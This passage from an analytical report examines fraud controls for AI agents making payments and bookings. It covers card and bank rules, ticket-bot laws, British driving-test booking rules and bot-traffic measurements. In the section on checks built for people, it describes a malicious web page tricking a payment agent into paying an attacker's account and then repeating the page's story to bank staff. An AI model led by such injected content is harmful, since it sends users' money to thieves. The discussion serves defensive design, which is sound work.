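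Local and open-source agents are the hardest to accommodate. A person who runs an agent on a laptop may have no domain, and a key of their own would identify them, which the draft forbids. An open-source project can't include a shared private key in its code, because anyone who downloaded it could sign as the project. It could run a server that signs requests for its users, but it would then take on much of an operator's role. Some open-source projects can still take part, since the first agents listed in Cloudflare's *The age of agents* included the open-source agent Goose.

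Poppy offers local agents a better option, because the user's sign-in can show whom the agent acts for even if the site doesn't recognize the agent's developer. But companies can still choose which agents to accept. Cloudflare's paper is mainly about hosted agents and treats local ones separately.

Sites could also avoid some of the harm by not penalising agents that don't sign their requests. Meunier and Major stress that a site can learn nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, which may come from a person, a script or a local agent. A site that wants protection from unsigned agents at booking should set a condition that an honest customer can meet in any browser, such as confirming by phone.

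### Adoption and attacks

A specification describes what happens when everyone follows it, so it can't show how many will or what attackers will try. The agent-hosting company Browserbase compares a signed identity to a passport, which is only as useful as the number of places that accept it. Muse signed few of its requests in October, and the four Poppy files that Park checked were out of date within days of the launch. Both schemes are young, so this is weak evidence that they will fail, but a site shouldn't assume that most honest agents will have a valid signed identity.

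The earlier worked example shows why both questions matter. The blunt gate on instant transfers had a net gain of $5,890 a month, after subtracting $17,910 for the legitimate attempts it turned away. Suppose half of the legitimate attempts come from signed agents that the site recognises, and the site lets every signed agent through. The cost of blocking legitimate attempts then halves to $8,955. If all the harmful attempts are still unsigned, the gate's net gain rises to $14,845.

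Attackers would notice the exemption, though, and could hijack a recognised agent or open an account with its operator. If half of the harmful attempts came through signed agents, the gain would fall to $445, less than with no exemption. The exemption is worthwhile only if signed agents account for less than about 31% of the harm.

A site can estimate that share by recording which disputed transactions came from signed agents. Until it has those records, it could let signed agents skip the gate only for small transfers and still ask the user to confirm large ones.

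## What card and bank fraud controls achieved

Signed agents are too new to show how criminals respond to changes in payment rules, but payments by people have a longer record. Since 2015, card networks and regulators have made three large changes to who must check a payment and who pays for fraud. Each is a natural experiment, a change that wasn't made for research but still allows a comparison.

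These cases involved real criminals who could go elsewhere, which sandbox tests rarely allow. The weakness of this evidence is that fraud also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the controls. In Austria, fraud in cashless payments cost €45.2 million in the first half of 2025, €70 million in the second half and €50.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to preliminary figures from the central bank, OeNB (2026). A bank that introduced a new check on January 1, 2026 might have credited it with the whole 27% fall from the previous half-year.

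### Chip cards in American shops

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied code won't work again. American shops had little reason to install chip terminals, because the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss when someone paid with a counterfeit card.

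On October 1, 2015, the card networks changed who paid for counterfeit fraud. The shop now paid if the customer had a chip card but the shop could only read the stripe. The bank still paid if it hadn't issued a chip card. The networks didn't need to inspect shops or ban old terminals. A shop could compare the price of a new terminal with the fraud it would otherwise pay for, and a bank could pass losses to shops that hadn't upgraded by sending out chip cards.

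Merchants and card issuers both adopted chips, but it took years. Visa (2019) counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million, about 80% of storefronts, in June 2019. Over the same period, the number of Visa chip cards rose from 159 million to 521 million.

By March 2019, counterfeit losses at merchants that had completed the chip upgrade were 87% lower than in September 2015. Losses fell by 62% across all American merchants, which is a better guide to what the change achieved because merchants that upgraded may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Visa decided which ones counted as upgraded. In Visa (2016), for example, a location had to clear an 80% threshold to count as fully chip-enabled. The fraud rate on all in-person card payments fell less, by 40%, probably in part because a chip doesn't stop someone from using a stolen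 card.

Some of the fraud seems to have moved to retailers that hadn't adopted chip cards. NACS's *Chip Cards Reduce Fraud for Some Retailers* describes early Visa data from retailers with a lot of fraud. Fraud fell significantly at five that had adopted chip cards and rose by 11.4% at five that hadn't. Ten retailers are too few to estimate how much fraud moved.

Criminals could also use stolen card numbers online, where the chip is not used. In 2015, counterfeiting made up 44% of American card fraud and misuse of card numbers made up 39%, according to Digital Transactions' *Counterfeiting’s Reign As the King of U.S. Payment Fraud*. In 2016, misuse of card numbers exceeded counterfeiting, according to the Federal Reserve (2018).

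That reversal is weaker evidence of displacement than it looks. A 12% fall in counterfeiting would have produced it even if online fraud had stayed the same. Card fraud was also growing quickly before the change. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) reports 30.4 million fraudulent payments by credit card in 2015, more than double the 14.0 million of 2012, and the new rule covered only the last three months of that period. Data breaches and the growth of online shopping would probably have increased online fraud even without the rule.

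### Two-step checks in Europe

Since 2020, EU law has required strong customer authentication, in which payers must provide two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). For remote payments, the resulting code works only for the amount and payee that the customer approved, so it fails if malware replaces a hotel's account number with a thief's.

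The payer's bank has to request the check, and the shop has to support it. By law, a bank that skips the check generally can't leave an innocent customer with the loss, and a shop or its bank that refuses to support the check has to compensate the payer's bank.

The main evidence comes from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Its data start in 2022, so they can't be compared with the years before the requirement. Card payments that went through the check had lower fraud rates than those that didn't. The card fraud rate was also about 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law may not require the check, than for domestic payments.

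The 17-fold gap probably overstates the benefit of the check. Payments to distant countries are more likely to be online, and remote card payments overall had 13 times the fraud rate of in-person ones. Much of the gap could therefore come from the type of payment rather than the missing check.

Bank transfers that went through the check had a higher fraud rate than those that skipped it, probably because banks skip it mainly when the risk is low. But some exemptions are less safe than others. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports higher fraud rates on some payments to "trusted beneficiaries" and to the customer's own accounts. If a thief can get an account onto the trusted list, later payments to it may need no check.

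Criminals also get past the check by persuading the customer to complete it. Fraud that relied on tricking the payer made up 65% of bank transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total bank transfer fraud grew by 24% to €2.5 billion, so losses from trickery rose from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while losses from other methods fell slightly. This pattern is consistent with displacement, but the figures can't show whether the same criminals changed their methods. EBA (2025) concludes that the check still works against older kinds of fraud and that manipulation of payers needs additional measures.

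### Refunds for tricked customers in the UK

Since October 7, 2024, UK banks have had to refund eligible victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal deceives a customer into sending money to an account outside the customer's control. The customer's bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days, and the bank that received the money has to pay half. Banks can refuse customers who took too little care, and they can deduct up to £100.

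Many banks already gave refunds under a voluntary code. Its members returned 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, compared with 17% at banks outside it. But the receiving bank generally paid nothing, so until the new rule it had little financial reason to look for accounts that criminals were using.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, describes how one firm outside the code responded. The firm's chief executive led a review of its fraud controls, and the firm then built new detection models, held risky payments for review and made its warnings clearer. Its losses were about 50% below forecast.

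| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of all scam losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses on scam payments abroad | £21 million | £60 million |

Frontier Economics estimates that seasonally adjusted monthly scam losses within the UK were 21% lower in the rule's first year than in April to December 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

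The rule applied to every bank on the same day, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. Frontier Economics instead compared banks by how much the rule could cost them. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. This supports the idea that liability drove the improvement, but banks with unusually high fraud in one period would tend to improve in the next anyway. The interviews also support the liability explanation, because several firms named the cost of refunds as the reason they had invested.

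The banks' trade association, UK Finance, objects that its figures show such fraud rising by 19% in 2025. But UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the customer sends the money. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 claims concern payments made before the rule. Because of this delay, nobody can yet say whether the rule has reduced investment scams.

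According to the latest figures from the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026), banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of eligible losses, in the 18 months to March 2026. The 65% in the table is lower because it also includes losses that the rule doesn't cover, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

Scammers switching to payments the rule doesn't cover could have cancelled about half the benefit. Annual losses on scam payments abroad, one of the types it leaves out, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise, the net reduction was only £34 million. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began in 2023, and the domestic figures already include many of those losses.

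Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and claims. Subtracting this from the £73 million leaves a benefit of £17 million to £29 million. When Frontier Economics also count the rise in foreign scams and an estimate for scams that victims haven't reported yet, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. They still think the rule was worthwhile because fraud would probably have grown without it. That seems likely, but they couldn't measure it.

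The rule's results are also partial evidence on the moral hazard that Chan and colleagues expect when someone else covers the loss. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of caution, and Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become more careless. However, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so most could not have changed their behaviour because of it. Users might be less careful with an agent that advertises refunds.

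### Lost sales and customers' time

Fraud statistics leave out honest customers whose cards fail or who give up at the checkout. Even a small loss of sales to these customers can cost more than the fraud that a new control prevents.

In the EEA in 2024, fraud made up 0.091% of the value of remote card payments, or €91 in every €100,000. Suppose a shop makes a 10% profit on each sale and adds a check that stops 80% of this fraud, saving €73. If the check made honest customers abandon more than €730 of orders, less than 1% of sales, the shop would lose more in profit than it saved. The €91 is the fraud that remained with existing checks in place, so this calculation doesn't show that shops should remove them.

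Asking customers to confirm every bank transfer is also hard to justify. About 20 in every million European transfers were fraudulent in 2024, and their average value was €2,155, so fraud came to about €43,000 per million transfers. If each confirmation took 33 seconds, as with the best display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a million would take about 9,200 hours. Even if they stopped all the fraud, they would save less than €5 per hour of customers' time.

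Fraud controls should question customers less often. Some UK banks stopped relying on simple value thresholds and now choose which payments to question based on the type of scam, the amount and the customer's risk. Frontier Economics found that the added friction fell mainly on riskier payments and that the use of fast transfers kept growing. One provider's data suggest that extra approval screens may make customers abandon payments. This matters a great deal to shops, but the evidence is thin.

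### How much money comes back

The time limits in this table are the usual ones. The last column shows the share of fraud losses that payment users in the EEA bore in 2024.

| Payment type | Time to dispute | Who usually bears the loss | Users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Often 120 days under card network rules | The merchant or the bank that issued the card | 38% |
| Bank debit | EU: 8 weeks for any reason, 13 months if unauthorised. US consumers: 60 days from the statement | The company that took the money, or a bank | 53% |
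| Instant transfer | UK scams: 13 months. Elsewhere, often no right to a refund if the customer approved the payment | UK: both banks. Elsewhere: usually the customer | About 85% for all bank transfers |
| Stablecoin | No standard right to dispute | The payer | No comparable figure |

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer tries to keep its value equal to that of a currency such as the dollar. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, no bank can reverse it. Some issuers can freeze tokens, but the victim has to report the theft before the thief moves or sells them.

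National figures differ widely from the averages, with users bearing as little as 12% of card fraud losses in some European countries and more than 87% in others. An agent company that promises "card protection" may therefore be offering customers quite different things in two neighbouring countries.

UK banks refunded 88% of eligible scam losses but recovered only 16% of the value of those claims from the thieves. In the formula for a gate's value, r is therefore 0.88 for eligible victims alone and 0.16 for victims and banks together. On instant transfers, the blunt gate in the earlier example would lose $19,070 a month if r is 0.88 and gain $3,970 if r is 0.16. As with chargebacks, a regulator should use the value that includes the banks' losses.

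Instant payments leave little time to stop a thief, but the average loss per fraudulent payment has been smaller so far. In the second half of 2024, it was €1,332 in the EU countries with full data, compared with €3,012 for ordinary bank transfers. Over three years, the number of instant payments rose by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%, so the share of payments that were fraudulent rose by about 39%. The fraudulent share of the money sent fell by about 9%. People mostly used instant transfers for personal payments in those years, and losses could grow as companies adopt them.

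Generous dispute rights expose merchants to friendly fraud, in which a cardholder makes a purchase, keeps the goods and tells the bank that the payment was fraudulent. The payment company Adyen says payment crime has declined overall but is moving towards hard-to-spot misuse by consumers and towards AI (Adams, 2026, *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*). Agents give dishonest customers a new excuse, because a merchant can rarely disprove a claim that the agent bought something on its own. A signed record of what the user allowed would help the merchant more than another puzzle at the checkout.

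### Checkout, new payees and account changes

For unverified agents, the payments surface divides into three kinds of action: paying a shop, sending money to someone new and changing account details.

The average fraudulent card payment in the EEA was only €76, and the buyer can usually dispute it. A site can let unverified agents make small purchases if it caps the amount and requires confirmation for unusual orders. The cap should be lower for goods a thief can resell immediately, such as gift cards, because there is no shipment for the merchant to stop.

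Agents can also increase older kinds of checkout fraud. In card skimming, criminals copy card details as a customer enters them, often by adding code to a shop's payment page. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reported a card-skimming campaign in 2026. An agent that types a stored card number into a compromised page exposes it just as a person would, and the agent may visit more unfamiliar shops in a day than its user would in a year. A one-time card number, like those Muse can get from Link, limits how a thief can use the copy. Criminals with thousands of stolen card numbers could also use agents to test and spend them.

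Losses from transfers to new payees are larger, and the money is hard to recover. A bank should hold the first payment an unverified agent sends to a new account until the customer confirms the recipient and the amount. Later payments to the same account need less attention, so an agent can still pay monthly rent. A site that lets users send stablecoins should be even stricter, since a payment to the wrong address may be irreversible.

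**Changes to payout or login details.** A new payout account, like a changed delivery address, causes harm later, when a hotel's income goes to a thief. Stolen logins make such changes possible. Scams and stolen credentials together account for more than half of fraud dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Scams Get Personal*. Adding a trusted payee, a new phone number or a recovery email address can also lead to later harm by weakening the checks on payments.

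Requiring confirmation for changes to payout details also creates little extra work for honest customers. Suppose a hotel receives 200 payments a month and changes its bank account once every five years. One confirmation would protect 12,000 payments. The site could ask for it through the old phone number or email address, then wait a day or two before paying into the new account. Agents rarely have a legitimate need to change payout details without their users, so a site could reasonably block unverified agents from doing so at all.

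### Checks that assume a person is paying

Several banks have blocked personal agents outright, but many of the controls banks have built for people can be adapted for agents. Linking an approval code to the amount and payee carries over best. If a traveller approves €400 to an airline, a hijacked agent can't use that approval to send €400 to someone else.

The link doesn't help if the agent has chosen the wrong payee. An attacker could use a malicious page to replace the account number on an invoice, and the agent would then ask its user to approve a payment to the attacker's account. The amount would look right and the code would be valid. This resembles the trickery that now dominates European transfer fraud, except that the attacker has to fool the agent first. Checking that the account holder's name matches the intended recipient could catch some of these payments, if the bank shows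 the result to the user and not only to the agent.

Codes sent by text or email are less reliable with agents, because an agent with access to its user's inbox can read and enter the code. The bank then knows only that someone or something could open the inbox. A fingerprint or face scan in the bank's own app still requires the person to be there.

UK banks also have staff who phone customers during a scam and help them reconsider. When an agent makes the payment, staff should still phone the customer instead of questioning the agent, because the agent could give fluent answers about the payment's purpose that only repeat what a malicious page told it.

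Refund rules are harder to apply to agents. The UK rule covers consumers who are tricked into authorising a payment. If a web page tricks the agent and the consumer never sees the payment, the bank might argue that the rule doesn't apply, or the consumer might argue that the payment was unauthorised. Until regulators settle this, banks can't be sure how much agents' mistakes will cost them, and some will prefer to refuse the payments.

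Card networks could repeat the method that worked for chip cards in 2015 and put fraud losses on whichever party hasn't adopted a safer credential for agents. The chip rule was easy to apply because the record of each purchase showed whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal could read it. But a payment an agent makes with an ordinary saved card may look the same as one its user makes. Mastercard's agent tokens and Google's mandates would record that an agent was involved, but only for the agents that use them.

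## The record of rules against ticket, appointment and reservation bots

Bookings differ from most purchases because the stock is scarce and expires. A hotel can never sell last night's empty room, and a refund doesn't let a fan attend a concert that is over. This can make a lost booking harder to undo than stolen money, which a bank can return.

The loss, L in the formula for a gate's value, can also be far larger than the price of the booking. A British learner driver who misses out on a driving test keeps the £62 fee but may wait months for another appointment. One in six job vacancies requires a driving licence, according to the Centre for Social Justice's *Twenty one-week driving test backlog locks NEETs out of a job*. In such cases, r stays low even if everyone gets a full refund.

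Some abusers buy places to resell them. Others hold places without paying, by leaving them in a basket or making reservations they can cancel for free. Resellers need a profit, so a rule that removes it should deter them. It won't deter someone who holds rooms only to hurt a hotel, so holds also have to be expensive or brief.

The longer a booking system holds a slot, the fewer requests a bot needs to keep it off the market. Learners booking a driving test in Great Britain have 15 minutes to complete the booking after they select an appointment, according to *Driving test appointments* by the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA). Software would have to take the same appointment 71 times a day to keep it unavailable for the almost 18 hours that the service is open, and a cap on repeated holds would prevent this. By contrast, a single hotel reservation with free cancellation can keep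 a room off the market for weeks.

### Ticket bots in New York

The New York Attorney General's office investigated ticket sales for more than three years and published its findings in January 2016. Brokers who used bots marked up tickets by 49% on average and sometimes by more than 1,000%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bots Used to Mark Up Thousands of Tickets, New York AG Says* (2016).

Fortune's *What New York's Attorney General Thinks About Ticket Bots* (2016) reports that sellers set aside, on average, only about 46% of tickets for the general public. Even blocking every bot from the public sale would therefore have protected fewer than half of the tickets.

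New York already banned ticket-buying software when six brokers settled with the Attorney General in April 2016 for about $2.8 million, according to Mondaq's *NY AG continues war on ticket buying bots*. The report showed that the state ban had not kept bots out.

### The federal BOTS Act

Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act later that year. The Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed against the broker Elite Events and Tickets, sets out the act's terms. The main prohibition is on circumventing a technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order in which people buy, whether or not software is used to do it. The act also bars anyone who took part in the circumvention, or should have known about it, from selling the resulting tickets.

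An AI agent that buys two tickets for its user, within the ticket limit, is probably acting legally if it doesn't get around the queue or another control, while a group of people buying by hand through fake accounts is not. The act covers only public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it doesn't protect restaurant reservations, hotel rooms or driving test appointments.

Congress also let ticket sellers decide how strong their controls should be, so the act is a useful test of a legal ban without required technical controls. These are the federal cases through October 2026.

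| Date filed | Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Three New York brokers | Over $31 million in penalties, of which they had to pay $3.7 million |
| August 2025 | Key Investment Group | The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case in November 2025 |
| September 2025 | Live Nation and Ticketmaster | A judge let the case proceed in September 2026 |
| July 2026 | Elite Events and Tickets | Over $10.7 million in penalties, of which it had to pay $300,000 |
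| October 2026 | REPS & Company | Newly filed |

The FTC has pursued seven businesses in almost ten years, but that count is a poor measure of how common violations are. The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group alone bought at least 379,776 Ticketmaster tickets in 14 months, according to infonews.ca's *FTC sues ticket reseller, saying it illegally exceeded purchase limits*. The suit against REPS alleges more than 18 million tickets and $120 million from reselling them, WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) reports. The count also partly reflects politics, because most of the cases followed a March 2025 executive order that told the FTC to make the act a priority.

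The penalties were also small compared with the profits. The FTC says Elite made over $3.5 million from 86,869 tickets to events where it exceeded the limit, or about $40 a ticket. The $300,000 it had to pay comes to $3.45 a ticket. The FTC suspended the rest of the penalty because the defendants said they couldn't afford it, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Ticket Broker Over Bulk Buying Tactics*. This makes Elite an example of Shavell's injurer who can't pay, although the settlement also restricts its future conduct, which may cost it more than the fine.

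The FTC's case against Ticketmaster could put responsibility on a company that can pay. The agency accuses Ticketmaster of enabling scalpers and profiting from them. It says the company took in $11 billion in fees on original and resold tickets between 2019 and 2024, according to Claims Journal (2025). A seller that earns a second fee when a scalper resells a ticket has less reason to enforce its own ticket limit.

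Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, replies that the FTC is distorting the act and punishing Ticketmaster for other people's abuse (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). If the FTC wins, ticket sellers will have something like the incentive that the 2015 chip-card rule gave American shops.

### What a per-person limit does to a reseller

One of Elite's targets was a Tate McRae concert in Cleveland. The purchase limits for McRae's concerts were between four and eight tickets, and the FTC says Elite used at least 55 accounts to buy 409. It paid $50 to $75 per ticket and resold them for about $120 to $200 each.

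At the midpoints, the margin is $97.50 a ticket. Elite advertised jobs paying buyers $400 to $600 in a good week for 80 to 120 tickets. Subtracting that pay, about $5 a ticket, leaves a margin of $92.50. The table also uses an invented setup cost of $10 per account and excludes resale fees and unsold tickets.

| Limit per account | Accounts | Tickets | Reseller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | $730 |
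| 8 | 55 | 440 | $40,150 |
| 4 | 55 | 220 | $19,800 |
| 4 | 110 | 440 | $39,600 |

Halving the limit halves the reseller's profit only if the number of accounts stays the same. By opening another 55 accounts, the reseller recovers all but $550 of the lost profit. The lower limit also prevents a family of five from buying seats together on one account. With a limit of four, an extra account is worthwhile for the reseller unless it costs more than $370.

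Elite's accounts seem to have cost far less than that. One recruit opened 28 Ticketmaster accounts with 28 email addresses, and a guidance document suggested moving the full stops in a Gmail address to make it look new. Ticketmaster also checked card numbers and IP addresses, so Elite used thousands of virtual cards and hid its buyers' locations. A browser that ran many sessions at once, making each appear to come from a different place, cost $175 a month.

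These checks caught some accounts. In February 2025, one of Elite's owners told managers that every buyer needed a disguised address because accounts were "getting busted". But many of the buyers were people, some in Egypt and the Philippines, who could have solved CAPTCHAs themselves.

### Tying tickets to people

Verified-fan queues ask buyers to register before a sale, and the seller then chooses whom to admit. Registration checks only the account, which can later be sold to someone else. Ticketmaster used such a queue for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour in 2022, but billions of requests from fans, bots and resellers still overwhelmed the site, and the company cancelled the sale to the general public, according to Samaa TV's *US FTC sues ticket reseller*. The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group bought Eras tickets through multiple accounts, some of them fake or purchased.

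Named tickets require buyers to prove who they are at the venue's door. A reseller could rent 110 personhood credentials for $550, at a hypothetical $5 each, but would struggle to get all 110 people to turn up at the concert. Honest fans who become ill can't pass on their tickets, so they lose their money unless the seller takes returns.

Companies' positions on named tickets follow their commercial interests. In 2016, Ticketmaster supported ending New York's ban on paperless tickets, which a seller can tie to the buyer. StubHub, a resale site, argued that an open market serves fans better, according to NPR's *Can't Buy a Ticket to That Concert You Want to See* (2016). There is little before-and-after data on named tickets, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

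Regulators could instead cap resale prices. *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026) argues for this and estimates that brokers and excessive service charges together add over $11 billion a year to American ticket prices. If resellers could charge only the original price, the margin in the example would disappear regardless of the number of accounts. A cap would be harder to enforce on private sales than on large resale sites.

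### Britain's driving-test rules

Driving tests provide the best before-and-after figures. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025), the average wait was 22 weeks in September 2025, and learners reportedly paid resellers up to £500 for a test that costs £62 on a weekday. DVSA's *Improving car driving test booking rules* reports that resellers could book with driving instructors' registration details or learners' own details, and that some ran tools that searched constantly for free appointments.

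Holding an appointment cost almost nothing because anyone who cancels at least ten working days ahead gets a full refund. A reseller could pay £6,200 up front to hold 100 weekday tests, then get refunds for any that didn't sell. Learners also held places, some by booking at distant centres and then repeatedly changing the booking to get an earlier test near home.

DVSA tightened the rules in three steps in 2026. On March 31, it cut the number of changes allowed per booking from six to two. From May 12, only learners could legally book or change their own tests. From June 9, they could move a test only to one of the three nearest centres.

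The limit on changes had a quick effect without requiring DVSA to detect bots. Swaps between learners fell from 61,018 in March to 39,608 in April, according to Parallel Parliament's *Driving Tests*, although total bookings also fell by 12%.

DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) gives figures from before and after all three steps.

| Measure | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
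| Weeks until at least 10% of appointments are free | 22.1 | 20.7 |
| Median weeks between booking and taking a test | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| Share of appointments still free | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Centres showing a 24-week wait | 182 | 143 |

Appointments became easier to find, but the typical learner waited longer. DVSA expected longer waits because it had closed the unofficial routes to earlier tests. Learners who used apps to book cancelled slots had lowered the median wait. The July figure was also too early to judge the learner-only rule, because about half of that month's candidates must have booked before or around the time it began. By October, the median had fallen to 10.3 weeks.

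The new rules can't explain all of the improvements, because DVSA also had 157 more examiners in July than a year earlier and carried out over 120,000 more tests in four months than in the same period of 2025. An earlier increase in supply had a larger effect. DVSA moved other staff into examining in the winter of 2023–24, and the average wait fell from 20.4 weeks in September to 15.3 in January, according to figures in *Driving Tests* (Lightwood, 2025). It had risen to 17.1 weeks by March.

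Booking rules mostly change who gets a driving test. They add capacity only if they fill appointments that would otherwise go unused. Candidates missed around 64,500 of almost two million tests booked in 2025, according to the Malvern Observer, so filling all of them would have added only about 3%. Fairer access is still a good reason for the rules. DVSA's figures don't include resale prices, which would show more directly whether resellers are earning less.

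DVSA backed the legal ban with other controls. Learners had to tick a declaration, though DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) said in May that there would be no additional identity checks at that stage. DVSA also removed instructors' access to the business booking system, which closed one of the resellers' main routes. By August, it had introduced identity and consent checks for swaps and a way to suspend accounts. A reseller who still manages to book a test has to use a real learner's details, and only that learner can take the test.

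### Restaurant reservations

New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act took effect on February 17, 2025. It bans websites and apps from listing or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant, but it doesn't ban resale as such (Weiss, 2025, *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations*).

Restrictions on resale marketplaces are easier to enforce than a ban on bots because a marketplace has to advertise. New York State's *N.Y. Gen. Bus. Law § 391-W* (2024) counts a separate violation for each restaurant on each day, so a site that lists 100 restaurants for a month would commit about 3,000. The law stopped Appointment Trader, a resale platform, from operating in New York City. But it doesn't stop someone from reserving ten tables under false names and selling the reservations in a private chat.

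Libertarian Guide's *Restaurant Reservation Markets Are Good. Outlawing Them Is Not* objects that the ban creates no new tables and only changes how people get them. That is right if diners use every resold reservation. The law's sponsor, Senator Nathalia Fernandez, blames resellers for late cancellations and no-shows, which leave tables empty. If she is right, the law could fill some of those tables.

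A count of no-shows before and after New York's law would help show whether it has worked. So far, the restaurant trade has offered a survey. The National Restaurant Association's *3rd party reservations unappetizing to customers* reports that almost 15% of recent diners said they had been charged for a reservation. The association supports such laws, and its survey can't show the effect of New York's. A deposit would discourage no-shows more directly than the law does.

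### AI agents and people who can't queue

There is little evidence that AI agents, as distinct from scripts, are already competing for scarce bookings. The 2026 complaint against Elite describes hired people, specialised browsers and disguised addresses, but no AI agents. DVSA refers only to automated tools. The closest case is from 2025, when Appointment Trader planned to return to New York with an AI chat interface. It hoped to rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, according to Columbia News Service's *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (2025). That plan was for selling reservations, and it doesn't show that an agent was booking tables.

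Agents could still make the existing problems worse. An agent might cost a reseller less than paying people about $5 a ticket for the same work, and it can adapt to website changes that would break a script.

Honest users could also overload a booking service. DVSA has no waiting list at most centres and can't notify learners about cancellations, so learners have to keep checking for them. If 100,000 learners each had an agent that checked every ten minutes, the service would receive about 10.6 million searches a day. DVSA already limits how often people can search, but a waiting list would remove the need for most of those searches.

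There is also a good argument for letting agents queue, because they could wait for people who find it hard to queue themselves, as a relative might. DVSA releases new appointments at 6am on Mondays, when a nurse may be finishing a night shift or a parent getting children ready for school. Some disabled people can't manage a long queue or a short time limit.

The argument is weaker when places go to whoever is fastest. If only some people have agents, they will get places ahead of those who don't, who include many of the people the argument is meant to help. If everyone has an agent, there will still be the same number of places, and they will go to the people with the quickest agents.

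DVSA's rules show the drawback of shutting out helpers altogether. Instructors can no longer see which tests are available, and several complained that they can't advise their pupils. DVSA now plans to let eligible learners who need support appoint someone to manage their bookings. A booking site could treat agents similarly by verifying the person once, allowing one booking per person and letting the agent wait for a slot.

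A site could allocate its scarcest places by lottery after taking requests for several days. It would still need to check that each person entered only once, but speed would no longer matter. The nurse's entry would have the same chance whether the nurse, a relative or an agent submitted it.

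## Measurements of scraping and of controls on it

Scraping a web page leaves it available to the next visitor, unlike booking the last driving test of the month. It does damage more slowly, by using up server capacity and creating copies that the site can't recall, and it can replace visits from people who would have seen the site's advertisements. A single request rarely matters, so a site needs to know how much automated traffic it gets and whether the senders stop when asked.

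### Training, search and single visits

People use the word "scraping" for activities with different purposes. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare now sorts AI bots by what they do. A training crawler copies pages in bulk to build or improve a model. A search crawler indexes pages so it can answer questions about them later. An agent, in Cloudflare's terms, visits pages in real time for one person, who is often waiting for the result.

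Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot collect pages for both search and training, so a site that blocks them to keep its pages out of training also disappears from their search results.

The share of AI traffic attributed to agents depends heavily on how "agent" is defined. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) covers traffic to the company's customers in 2025. Training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI traffic, and "scrapers" that fetch fresh information for AI products made up 31.9%. Agents reached only 1.7% by December. But one bot, ChatGPT-User, which opens pages in response to people's questions, produced 31.8% of the year's AI traffic. HUMAN evidently doesn't count it as an agent. Cloudflare does, and under its definition agents would make up about a third of the same traffic.

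### How often agents read, log in and buy

By early June 2026, bots accounted for 57.4% of traffic to web pages on Cloudflare's network, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026). Cloudflare's chief executive had predicted in March that bots wouldn't exceed half of traffic until the end of 2027, Fortune (2026) reports. Most of this traffic doesn't come from agents carrying out tasks for users. Training made up 52% of crawler traffic on the network, up from 22% a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026).

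HUMAN found that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year (about 80-fold), from a base of almost nothing. The growth hasn't been steady. Akamai, another security company, recorded a 42% rise in AI bot requests in December 2025 while agent traffic fell, and HUMAN's count of agent traffic dipped in May 2026.

Agents' share of online traffic is uncertain. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), HUMAN's chief executive says agents make up about 2% of all the online traffic the company observed. AI traffic is only part of that total, so this conflicts with the figure of 1.7% of AI traffic, and the 2% probably refers to AI traffic too.

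HUMAN, Akamai and Cloudflare all sell protection against bots, so alarming growth figures help their sales, and their customers aren't a random sample of the web. HUMAN's figures on which pages agents visit are probably less biased by its commercial interest, because a small share of visits to checkout pages doesn't help it sell fraud protection. The figures for May come from PPC Land and those for June from HUMAN Security.

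| Type of page | Share of agent traffic, 2025 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and search | 77.0% | 76.4% | 79% |
| Account | 8.8% | 6.4% | 5.7% |
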